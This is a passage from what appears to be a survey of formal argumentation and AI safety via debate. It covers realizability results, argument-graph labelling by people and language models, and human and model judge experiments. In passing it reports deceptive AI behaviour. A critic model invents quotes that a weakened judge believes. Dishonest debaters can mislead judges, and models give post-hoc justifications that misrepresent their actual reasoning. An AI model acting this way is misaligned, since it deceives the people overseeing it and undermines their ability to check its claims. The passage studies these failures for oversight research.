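No choice of uncertain premises gives the original five completions. If Alice replaced an uncertain inference with an uncertain premise, such as "passing tests show that the code works", she would add a fourth argument to the diagram, because every premise in ASPIC+ is also an argument.

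The result is consistent with a practical difficulty in choosing arguments for a judge. Two judges may accept the same facts but differ in which inferences they can follow, and a model that records only those facts would represent both judges identically.

### What extra arguments cost a reader

Realizability results depend heavily on whether a framework may contain arguments that don't appear in the collection. Strass doesn't allow any, and neither do Linsbichler and colleagues. One reason is that each extra argument doubles the number of sets a program may have to search. Linsbichler and colleagues also object that such arguments would be "purely technical with an unclear dialectical meaning", and that allowing them would make most realizability problems much easier or even trivial. Strass nevertheless calls the ban "quite restrictive" and thinks it should be possible to add a reasonable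 number of extra arguments.

Some extra arguments are hard to interpret. Suppose a team must run at least one of three safety checks, which leaves seven permitted combinations. A natural framework has a "run" argument and a "skip" argument for each check, and the two attack each other. This framework has eight stable extensions, because it also allows the team to skip all three checks.

No other choice of attacks among these six arguments works. A combination that skips only the first check is stable only if one of its members attacks "run the first check". The two other "run" arguments can't attack it, because the team may run all three checks. The first "skip" argument must therefore attack the first "run" argument, and the same holds for the other two checks. But then the three "skip" arguments attack every "run" argument, so they form a stable extension.

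Baumann describes a way to remove an unwanted extension like this one. The designer adds a self-attacking argument that every "run" argument also attacks. The three "skip" arguments don't attack the new argument, so they are no longer a stable extension. Each of the seven permitted combinations includes a "run" argument, so it remains stable. The extra argument is hard to interpret, since nobody could ever accept it. In an English debate, someone could say, "You have to run at least one check."

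The three claims about the meeting need a different kind of extra argument, one that can belong to an extension. ASPIC+ produces such arguments naturally. If $m$, $d$ and $r$ are premises that anyone may dispute, and the user adds the strict rules that any two of them imply that the third is false, the framework gains three arguments:

- The meeting was on Monday and Carol wrote the report the next day, so she didn't write it on Monday.
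- The meeting was on Monday and Carol wrote the report on Monday, so she didn't write it the day after the meeting.
- Carol wrote the report on Monday, the day after the meeting, so the meeting wasn't on Monday.

Each of these arguments attacks the claim it denies and the other two arguments in the list, which both use that claim as a premise. No argument can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule, so the original claims don't attack any of the new arguments. There are now three stable extensions, each containing two of the original claims and the argument against the third. Removing the new arguments from each extension leaves exactly the three pairs.

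Baumann reports that Dyrkolbotn proved a more general result in 2014 about labellings, which mark each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Under the preferred rule, a Dung framework can realize any finite set of labellings if it may contain extra arguments that the final labellings leave out.

The extra arguments in the ASPIC+ example are easy to understand, but they make the framework larger. A SETAF needs three claims and three joint attacks, whereas this framework has six arguments and nine attacks. If there were ten claims, any nine of which could be true together but not all ten, a SETAF would need ten joint attacks and the ASPIC+ version would need 100 ordinary ones. In the terms used for debate languages, the extra arguments fix a failure of representational expressiveness but may cause a failure of succinctness. A debater who writes in English can avoid both failures by saying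 that the ten claims can't all be true, so the limits of Dung frameworks don't apply to debate in natural language.

### Acceptable positions and true ones

Realizability is about which claims someone can accept together, but a judge in AI debate needs to find out which of them are true. Suppose the meeting was on Monday and Carol wrote the report on Tuesday. The SETAF for the three claims correctly shows that at least one of them is false, but it has the same three extensions whichever one is false. To reject $r$, the judge needs further evidence, such as the date on Carol's file.

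A framework can also have a false position as its only extension. If the debaters mention only $m$ and $r$, and neither attacks the other, the framework accepts both. Any single set of claims, true or false, is realizable in a Dung framework with no attacks. Even general ADFs, which can realize every collection, don't help a judge choose between two positions if the debaters can send the same messages whichever one is true.

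The formalisms also assume that the attacks or acceptance conditions are correct. Suppose the meeting took place in Tokyo on Monday, and Carol wrote the report there on Tuesday morning. It was still Monday in California, and the colleague who says she wrote it on Monday was using California time. Each of the three claims is true as its speaker meant it, so the joint attacks in the SETAF are mistaken. A debater who notices this has to dispute the conflict itself, and no argument in a SETAF can do that. Linsbichler and colleagues mention other extensions of Dung's model that allow attacks on attacks. In ASPIC+, the user could replace the strict rules with named defeasible ones, which a debater could undercut by pointing out the time difference.

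## Translating real arguments into formal frameworks

People argue in ordinary language, so before a rule can mechanically compute a verdict on a real debate, someone has to use judgment to find the arguments in the transcript, supply the premises that speakers left out, and label each relation between arguments as attack or support. Some methods also require them to assign each argument a strength.

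### One radio exchange, step by step

Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, take a short exchange about debt through most of these steps. It comes from BBC Radio 4's *Moral Maze* in June 2012. Claire Fox of the Institute of Ideas asked whether writing off debts might be unhelpful to ordinary people, because it involves no discipline and savers need discipline. Nick Dearden, director of the Jubilee Debt Campaign, agreed "in some ways", saying that a smooth economy has to encourage certain behaviour, as South Korea did when it encouraged saving. But he added that we have already written off massive debts, just not those of the people who most need it.

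Cerutti and colleagues start from an existing map of the exchange and build four arguments from it (the names are added here):

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Korea* | South Korea encouraged saving. | An economy has to encourage certain behaviour. |
| *Discipline* | An economy has to encourage certain behaviour. | Savers need discipline. |
| *Harm* | Write-offs involve no discipline, and savers need discipline. | Write-offs don't help ordinary people. |
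| *Unfair* | We have written off massive debts, but not for those most in need. | Savers don't need discipline. |

**Finding the arguments.** The table already leaves things out. It records Fox's question and Dearden's partial agreement as unqualified statements. It also doesn't show that *Discipline* uses Dearden's words to support Fox's claim, so a judge who saw only the table would not know that Dearden had conceded anything.

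**Supplying what is missing.** Dearden never said that savers don't need discipline. His remark about past write-offs has no stated conclusion, and the map supplies one. He may equally well have meant that write-offs would help ordinary people if they reached them. The choice changes the result:

| Conclusion of *Unfair* | Attacks | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| Savers don't need discipline. | *Unfair* and *Discipline* attack each other, and *Unfair* attacks *Harm*. | {*Korea*} |
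| Write-offs would help ordinary people. | *Unfair* and *Harm* attack each other. | {*Korea*, *Discipline*} |

On the second reading, a cautious judge accepts that savers need discipline. On the first, the same judge leaves the question open.

Cerutti and colleagues allow for incomplete reasoning with "approximate arguments", which need not contain everything their conclusion requires. In the extreme case, an approximate argument is just a claim with no premises. LARA, a notation for scientific arguments described in *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), instead reports missing support without filling it in. It checks whether each argument contains the support that its stated rule of inference requires, and marks any claim that has no complete argument as a "gap". This avoids attributing to speakers things they didn't say, but someone still has to choose the right rule of inference.

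**Assigning strengths.** Many recent systems give each argument a number from 0 to 1 and combine the numbers with a formula. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use one called DF-QuAD. It first combines the attackers' strengths $a_i$ and the supporters' strengths $s_j$:

$$v_a = 1 - \prod_i (1 - a_i), \qquad v_s = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_j).$$

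It then moves the claim's starting score $v_0$ towards 0 or 1:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \geq v_s, \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the claim that savers need discipline starts with a score of 0.5. Dearden's remarks about incentives support it with strength 0.6, and his remark about past write-offs attacks it with strength 0.7. The claim ends with a score of 0.45, and the system rejects it because that is below 0.5. If the attack had a strength of 0.5, the claim would end at 0.55 and the system would accept it. Nobody on the programme said anything that would determine whether the attack's strength should be 0.7 or 0.5.

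The first step also affects the score. If the system splits the supporting argument into two, one about incentives and one about South Korea, and gives each a strength of 0.6, their combined strength is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. The claim's final score is then 0.57, even though Dearden's words are the same.

**Computing the verdict.** The map does show the judge one connection that would be harder to see in the transcript. On the first reading, deciding between *Discipline* and *Unfair* also settles *Harm*, because *Harm* is acceptable only if *Unfair* is rejected.

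### How people label attacks and supports

The labelling step would matter less if people agreed on which statements attack which. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested whether people agree, using two written dialogues about flu vaccines. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk and kept 40 responses for each dialogue, from a total of 69 people who had passed tests of language, attention and comprehension.

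Each dialogue unfolded in five steps. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-level scale, explained their ratings, and said how each statement related to the earlier ones. The table shows how they labelled four of these relations, as percentages of all answers:

| Later statement | Earlier statement | Attack | Support | Related, unsure how | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
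| Hospital staff are exposed to flu a lot, so shots would be good for them. | Hospital staff don't need flu shots. | 60.5 | 31.5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| The vaccine doesn't cause flu. | The vaccine causes flu. | 52.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| The vaccine contains thimerosal, a preservative based on mercury. | The vaccine contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. | 63.8 | 18.8 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
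| The vaccine contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. | The children's vaccine contains no mercury compounds. | 11.7 | 75.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

At each step of the first dialogue, at most half of the 40 participants recognised all the attacks that Polberg and Hunter had intended, and only 30% did at the last step. Seven participants recognised all of them at every step.

Confusion about the task probably explains some of this. The second row is a plain contradiction, yet participants called it support in more than a fifth of their answers, and Polberg and Hunter accept that the questions may have been more confusing than they expected. They also analysed 16 participants who had mostly seen the intended relations. In that group, 81% called the contradiction an attack and nobody called it support. But this doesn't show how well careful readers agree, because Polberg and Hunter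 chose the group for giving the intended answers.

Other disagreements were reasonable. One participant accepted both statements in the first row, reasoning that staff shouldn't have to get a shot but would benefit from one. The attack in the third row depends on the unstated premise that a preservative is not a stabiliser. Some participants took thimerosal to be a stabiliser, which turns the attack into support. A debater could ask what the speaker meant by "stabiliser", but a program can't do this when it labels a finished transcript.

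The fourth row shows why Polberg and Hunter conclude that frameworks need support as well as attack. In Dung's model, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers. When the statement about stabilisers first appeared, nobody had yet attacked the claim that the children's vaccine contains no mercury, so there was nothing to defend it against. Most participants still saw the statement as a reason to believe the claim.

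They also conclude that frameworks need degrees of belief, because most participants used at least four levels of agreement, while Dung's model has only "accepted", "rejected" and "undecided". They review an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues that supports this conclusion. Participants believed less strongly that a car had slowed down after reading that its brake fluid was empty. Their belief recovered only partly when they read that the car had just been serviced, whereas in Dung's model an argument recovers completely when its attacker is defeated.

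The mismatch between the participants' opinions and the grounded extension is larger. The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots. The second speaker replies that shots would be good for them, and the two then take turns objecting to that reply and answering the objections. Under the intended attacks, the grounded extension excludes the opening claim at step one, includes it at step two, and switches again at every later step. But 75% of participants disagreed with the claim at all five steps, and another 17.5% agreed with it at all five.

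Polberg and Hunter think participants relied on what they already knew or believed, including the false belief that flu shots cause flu, sometimes without saying so. A graph of the transcript leaves out these undisclosed premises, even when they determine the judge's opinion. In AI debate, the debaters also couldn't respond to them.

### How much of the graph language models recover

Language models now do much of this labelling. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on debates that people had already turned into graphs. These were the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, with 325 arguments and 303 relations in total. The models received only a numbered list of the arguments, in debate order, and had to rank them by strength.

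Sanayei and colleagues compared these rankings with those of QuAD, a formula related to DF-QuAD, which used the graph. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With a plain instruction, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets of debates. With three worked examples of step-by-step analysis, it rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play.

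Longer debates were harder. With the worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments, 0.33 for the one with 39 and 0.28 for the one with 33. On DebatePedia, the correlation under the plain instruction also varied with argument length. It was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. The worked examples largely removed this difference.

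To test the effect of order, the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing the relations between them. They tested only Llama 3 70B this way, and the correlation with worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently used an argument's place in the conversation to help identify what that argument was answering.

These correlations are hard to interpret as a measure of good judgement. QuAD gave every argument the same starting strength of 0.5, so its scores couldn't distinguish a true argument from a false one that nobody had attacked. A model that correctly ranked the false one lower would have a lower correlation with QuAD. *GRASP* (2026), which presents another method for ranking arguments from a graph, warns that its rankings do not measure truth and may inherit errors from a poor graph.

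A second test by Sanayei and colleagues measures translation errors more directly. They asked the models to reconstruct the graph and counted a relation as correct only if the model linked the right two arguments and labelled the link correctly. The scores below combine the share of the model's relations that were right with the share of the true relations that it found:

| Debates | Arguments | No examples | One example | Three examples |
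|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Even in the best result for the first act, almost half of the relations the model drew were wrong. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. The results are still a reason to measure these errors before relying on a verdict computed from a model's graph.

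### When a model writes the arguments and a formula decides

Freedman and colleagues have a language model write the arguments, which avoids the problem of reading a debate. In the simplest version of their *argumentative LLMs*, the model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. It gives each argument a strength, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict. In the larger version, the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

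In one example, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument has a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument has a strength of 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have ended at only 0.575. To reach 0.75, it must have started at about 0.71, so its starting strength accounts for most of the difference between 0.5 and 0.75.

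The accuracy figures show the same effect. This table gives the percentage of true-or-false claims that two of the models classified correctly, using the simplest version of the method:

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model scores the claim first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
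| Questions needing several steps | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Accuracy was seven to nine points lower when the verdict depended only on the arguments than when the model scored the claim first. The full method was about as accurate as asking the model directly.

Freedman and colleagues defend the method mainly on the grounds that a person can see why the system reached a verdict and change the part that seems wrong. This is possible because the arguments and scores in an argumentative LLM determine the verdict, whereas a model's explanation in ordinary prose may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. A user noticed the faulty reasoning in that argument and lowered its strength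 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict.

They also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side, or adding another such argument, never lowers the claim's final score. The final score may stay the same, however. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, for example, further attackers make no difference. The result holds for any user, including one who lowers the score of a sound argument.

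Later systems change different steps. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a system that trains both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores them. The system can answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". ArgRAG builds its graph from retrieved documents. ArgCheck uses a grounded extension to choose which evidence to accept. A language model then makes the final decision.

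*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several such methods on six collections of debates, including US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right 74.4% of the time when it answered directly, compared with 65.7% for the method of Freedman and colleagues.

Han and colleagues did better by building the graph around the people in the debate. For each speaker, a model writes an argument from that person's point of view, and a second model gives the proposed answer a starting score. The full method was right 78.4% of the time, but the second model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the graph added only 1.4 points.

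These figures measure how well a method predicts outcomes such as who won or whether someone changed their mind, not how well it finds the truth. The model may also add reasons to a speaker's argument, so the verdict can depend on a point that nobody in the debate made. When debate is used for oversight, this could help a debater who failed to answer an objection.

In their fact-checking method, a design choice can hide a conflict. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. If they are equally credible, neither attacks the other, so the grounded extension can contain both. The final model still receives all the evidence and may detect the contradiction, but the list of accepted evidence doesn't show it.

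### Who checks the graph

Critics of these systems object that the hard judgements are made before the formula computes a verdict. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) points out that such systems compute verdicts from argument graphs whose strengths and labels nobody has checked. Developers who do check a generated graph usually ask another language model to review it.

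To test such a reviewer, Bąba and Chudziak inserted errors such as missing fields and circular support into human-drawn graphs for 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught between 96% and 100% of each kind of error. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it gave different verdicts on identical input for 6.2% of the correct graphs. Some of its objections came from treating a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program found every inserted error in about a millisecond per graph and raised no false alarms.

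One proposal is to run exact checks first and use language models only for what those checks can't decide. This is sensible, but the exact checks cover only the form of an argument graph. They can detect that an argument supports itself in a circle, but they can't determine whether Dearden was denying that savers need discipline.

For disputes like that, Bąba and Chudziak suggest that models debate when the system is unsure, and that a human decide if the debate doesn't settle it. They advise against debating labels the system is confident about, because in an earlier study of theirs this created doubt without improving accuracy. In AI debate, the debaters could likewise challenge any link in the graph as they would any other claim. The judge would then face a much smaller question than the original, though the flu experiment suggests that readers can disagree even on small questions about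 which argument attacks which.

As Freedman and colleagues say, a visible graph makes errors easier to correct, but only if the reader can find them. Cerutti and colleagues say that people need considerable training to read argument graphs, and they recommend translating the results back into English, which is another translation that can introduce errors.

### Using the type of argument to choose the questions

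A system can also use argumentation theory without building a graph. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument, called *schemes*, each with critical questions that test it. Dearden's point about South Korea is an argument from example, and one of its critical questions is whether the example is true.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, use these questions to test nine language models on 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer:

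1. The model gives its verdict. The researchers record both the reasoning before it and the justification the model offers afterwards.
2. A judge model identifies the scheme and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score the answers on whether the claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settle disagreements about whether an answer fails.

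The models failed at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored cases, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of these failures. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, but the other judge, GPT-5.4, found Claude's defences insufficient about as often, which suggests that Claude's high failure rate was not due to its own harshness as a judge.

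The researchers could read the reasoning of eight of the models. These models used a different scheme in their justification than in their reasoning on 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. They argued from consequences about twice as often in their justifications as in their reasoning, so someone who read only the justifications would get a distorted idea of how the models had decided. Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors, because a single judge model identified all the schemes.

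This approach needs much less translation than a full graph, and the questions fit the argument the model actually made. But a well-defended verdict can still be wrong, and misidentifying the scheme leads to the wrong questions.

The scoring also tends to favour models that stick to their position. The models rarely contradicted themselves, and most failures came from weakening or qualifying a claim under questioning. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't separate a justified concession from evasion. They see the same bias in AI debate, where researchers have treated debaters who concede a provably false position as noise in the results.

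## Experiments in which the judge depends on the debaters' words

In most experiments with language models, the judge reads what the debaters wrote and picks an answer, without anyone turning the debate into a graph. How much the limits of the language matter depends on what else the judge can see. Some experiments hide the decisive evidence, such as a story or a picture, so the judge learns about it only through the debaters. Others show the judge the whole problem, so the debaters can add only arguments about it.

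Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. This comparison shows what an opponent adds, but little about the effect of the language, because the adviser and the debaters normally write the same kind of English. Testing whether the language limits the judge requires changing the messages while keeping the debaters, judge and questions the same, which few experiments do.

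### Stories the judge cannot read

Early studies used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Later studies got better results with longer debates about science fiction stories the judge had never seen.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters could be verified quotes, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they came word for word from the story. The two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

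In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. A program checked every quote against the story and marked only exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words. When a single adviser replaced the debaters, it had three turns of up to 300 words, so the judge read about the same amount.

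In both studies, the adviser argued for the right answer half of the time and for a wrong one the other half. The first two rows of the table come from Michael and colleagues and the last two from Khan and colleagues:

| Debaters or adviser | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
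| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 made poor use of its quotes. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% when people debated.

Verified quotes gave these judges evidence they could trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right. Partway through the study, 16 of the 21 human judges filled in a questionnaire, and 81% of them said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

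The judges also learned from claims that no quote supported. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, while judges with a single adviser saw 5.8% and did worse. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so the debater doesn't need to prove it. Unrefuted claims play a similar role in the pixel game with photographs.

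When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several possible arguments for each turn, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers later work by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues, reports that debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

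### Where the mistakes came from

Both teams read the transcripts of debates in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer, and they recorded what went wrong. The table gives the percentage of these debates with each problem. One debate can have several problems, and a dash means the team did not use that category.

| Problem | Human debaters | Language-model debaters |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46 | 67 |
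| The honest debater did not answer the opponent's arguments | 21 | 26 |
| The judge missed or misread something important | 38 | 25 |
| Quotes could not easily show the right answer | – | 26 |
| The right answer required large inferences or guesses | 4 | 14 |
| Even an attentive judge would find the debate hard to follow | 4 | 9 |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8 | – |

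In the debates between language models, the honest debater often failed to quote a passage in the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved a false claim. This was the most common problem, and it had little to do with the language.

The language is more likely to be a limit where quotes can't easily show the right answer. For example, no short quote can show that a character never learns a secret, because the evidence is the rest of the story. The debaters in the MNIST experiment had a similar problem with black pixels.

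Neither team counted how often an honest debater ran out of space. The human debaters used an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters allowed in each round, so the limit may have kept them from making some arguments. The error counts can't show how many, or whether those arguments would have changed the verdict.

It is also hard to tell whether a judge who read an argument understood it. A judge who misses an argument that the researchers found clear may have been careless, or may have found it harder to follow than they did. Few debates were hard for an attentive judge to follow, but they were about science fiction stories, which require no specialist knowledge. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions, both debaters may do best with arguments too complex for the judge, who would then have no basis for a decision.

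With a single dishonest adviser, judges often missed key evidence because the adviser, though able to quote it, had no reason to. Judges failed to get this evidence from the adviser in 52% of the wrong verdicts in the study by Michael and colleagues and 74% in the study by Khan and colleagues.

Judges can also understand both debaters and still choose badly. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one debater appealed to a cognitive bias. Judges favoured that debater in 62% of the 196 verdicts they explained in writing.

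### Pictures described in words

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) hid a picture, rather than a story, from the judge. The debaters were four models that can process images and text, and the judge was a text-only model. The questions ranged from yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows to college-level problems.

For each debate, the researchers chose a question on which two of the models disagreed and let each defend the answer it had given. The judge read a detailed description of the picture from each debater, followed by two rounds of argument. In the version with a single adviser, the judge read one description and asked the adviser questions. The table gives accuracy on the questions that caused disagreement:

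| Model | Alone | As single adviser | In debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The large gains for the weaker models are partly a result of the design. When a weak model disagrees with a better one, a judge can improve on the weak model's answers by siding with its opponent more often. The results for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, are a better measure of the benefit. Debate improved on Qwen2.5-VL's own answers by 5.5 points, but on its performance as a single adviser by only 0.6. When one debater was much more accurate than the other, the judge's verdicts could be worse than the better debater's own answers.

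The experiment shows that descriptions can carry enough information to be useful, even without anything like a verified quote. But it doesn't show how much information they lose, because the researchers did not compare this judge with one who could see the picture. The judge in a debate also received two descriptions instead of one, which might have helped even without any argument. The judge was a much larger model that specialised in reasoning, so it may have solved some problems from the descriptions better than the debaters could.

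### Code and puzzles the judge can see

When the judge can see all the evidence, the debaters do not need to relay it. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found that debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser in such tasks.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out an abstract rule and applying it to a grid. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The single adviser used for comparison was the same proposer without a critic. Gemini 3 Flash, a judge, solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a debater, solved 62.5%.

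The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100 with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. They also examined transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked something out for themselves instead of summarising the debaters. The last two columns give the percentage who did:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with debate | Checked, single adviser | Checked, debate |
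|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the improvement in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In all three pairings where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers.

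The judges in the second and third rows reported the critic's opinion instead of checking it. But their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a more expressive language would have given the critics little more to say. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, especially since both conditions failed in the same two pairings.

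The critic's opening message accounted for almost all of the benefit, and later rounds changed few verdicts. This makes sense for tasks where a good objection can be short, such as an input on which a program fails, and the judge can test it against the problem. The result is weaker evidence about debates over a long report, where each objection may start a new dispute.

Kenton and colleagues found signs that a critic may be able to tell whether a solution is right but unable to convince the judge. In their mathematics experiments, they trained one critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this well. Another, trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly, even though the judge could read the whole solution. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or may have given the critic inconsistent feedback. The experiment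 can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that the critic never found a clear way to explain the errors.

A judge that can see the evidence may still not check it. In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotes from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A program like the one that checked quotes from stories could have caught the invented quotes, but the critic could still have misrepresented what a real quote meant.

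A rebuttal from the solver helped this weakened judge but not the stronger one. With the stronger judge, training with a critic still improved the solver. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when a program checked its answers.

### Scientific claims the judge cannot check

Carro and colleagues also gave their judges no hidden text to ask about. The debates concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). The setup had no equivalent of verified quotes. Unlike someone who can run a program, a judge who didn't know the subject could only assess whether each side sounded plausible and consistent.

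The study included 507 people and many model judges. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, and then chose again. In a separate group, people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table compares the people who read debates with models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
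|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma-3-4B became significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

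Carro and colleagues conclude that people can correct their judgments through debate but that weaker models mostly can't. That conclusion needs some caution, because most of the models already answered most questions correctly before the debate and had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to hold a general belief that was true in only half of the cases, accuracy before the debate fell to around 50%. Debate then raised it from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed it for the other three large models.

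People and models read debates from the same collection, so the differences between them can't come only from how the debaters wrote. Gemma-3-4B's final answers don't show whether it was unable to follow the arguments or followed them and believed the wrong side.

The rules were also meant to prevent debaters from exploiting ambiguity. Each debater had to keep to one general position throughout. For example, a debater who said that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight could not later suggest that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Carro and colleagues thought that without this rule, both debaters might drift towards the same position and merely word it differently. They did not run debates without the rule, so its effect is unknown.

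Discussing a debate in groups after reading it did not help judges make up for what it left unclear, and their accuracy stayed at about 62%. When their separate votes were combined, with more weight given to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

### Experiments that change the messages

Khan and colleagues ran the clearest test of how the debaters' language affects the judge. They used GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge, and let the debaters send only verified quotes, only their own arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotes alone, because adding arguments helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. It did worst with arguments alone, since a dishonest debater could then lie more easily.

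This result doesn't show that a poorer language is better in general. Quotes alone can settle many questions about a story, but a line quoted from a program rarely shows that the program will fail unless someone explains why. The researchers also made this comparison only with a model judge. In their main experiments, they allowed both quotes and arguments because people find the combination more natural to read. No one seems to have made a similar comparison with more recent models.

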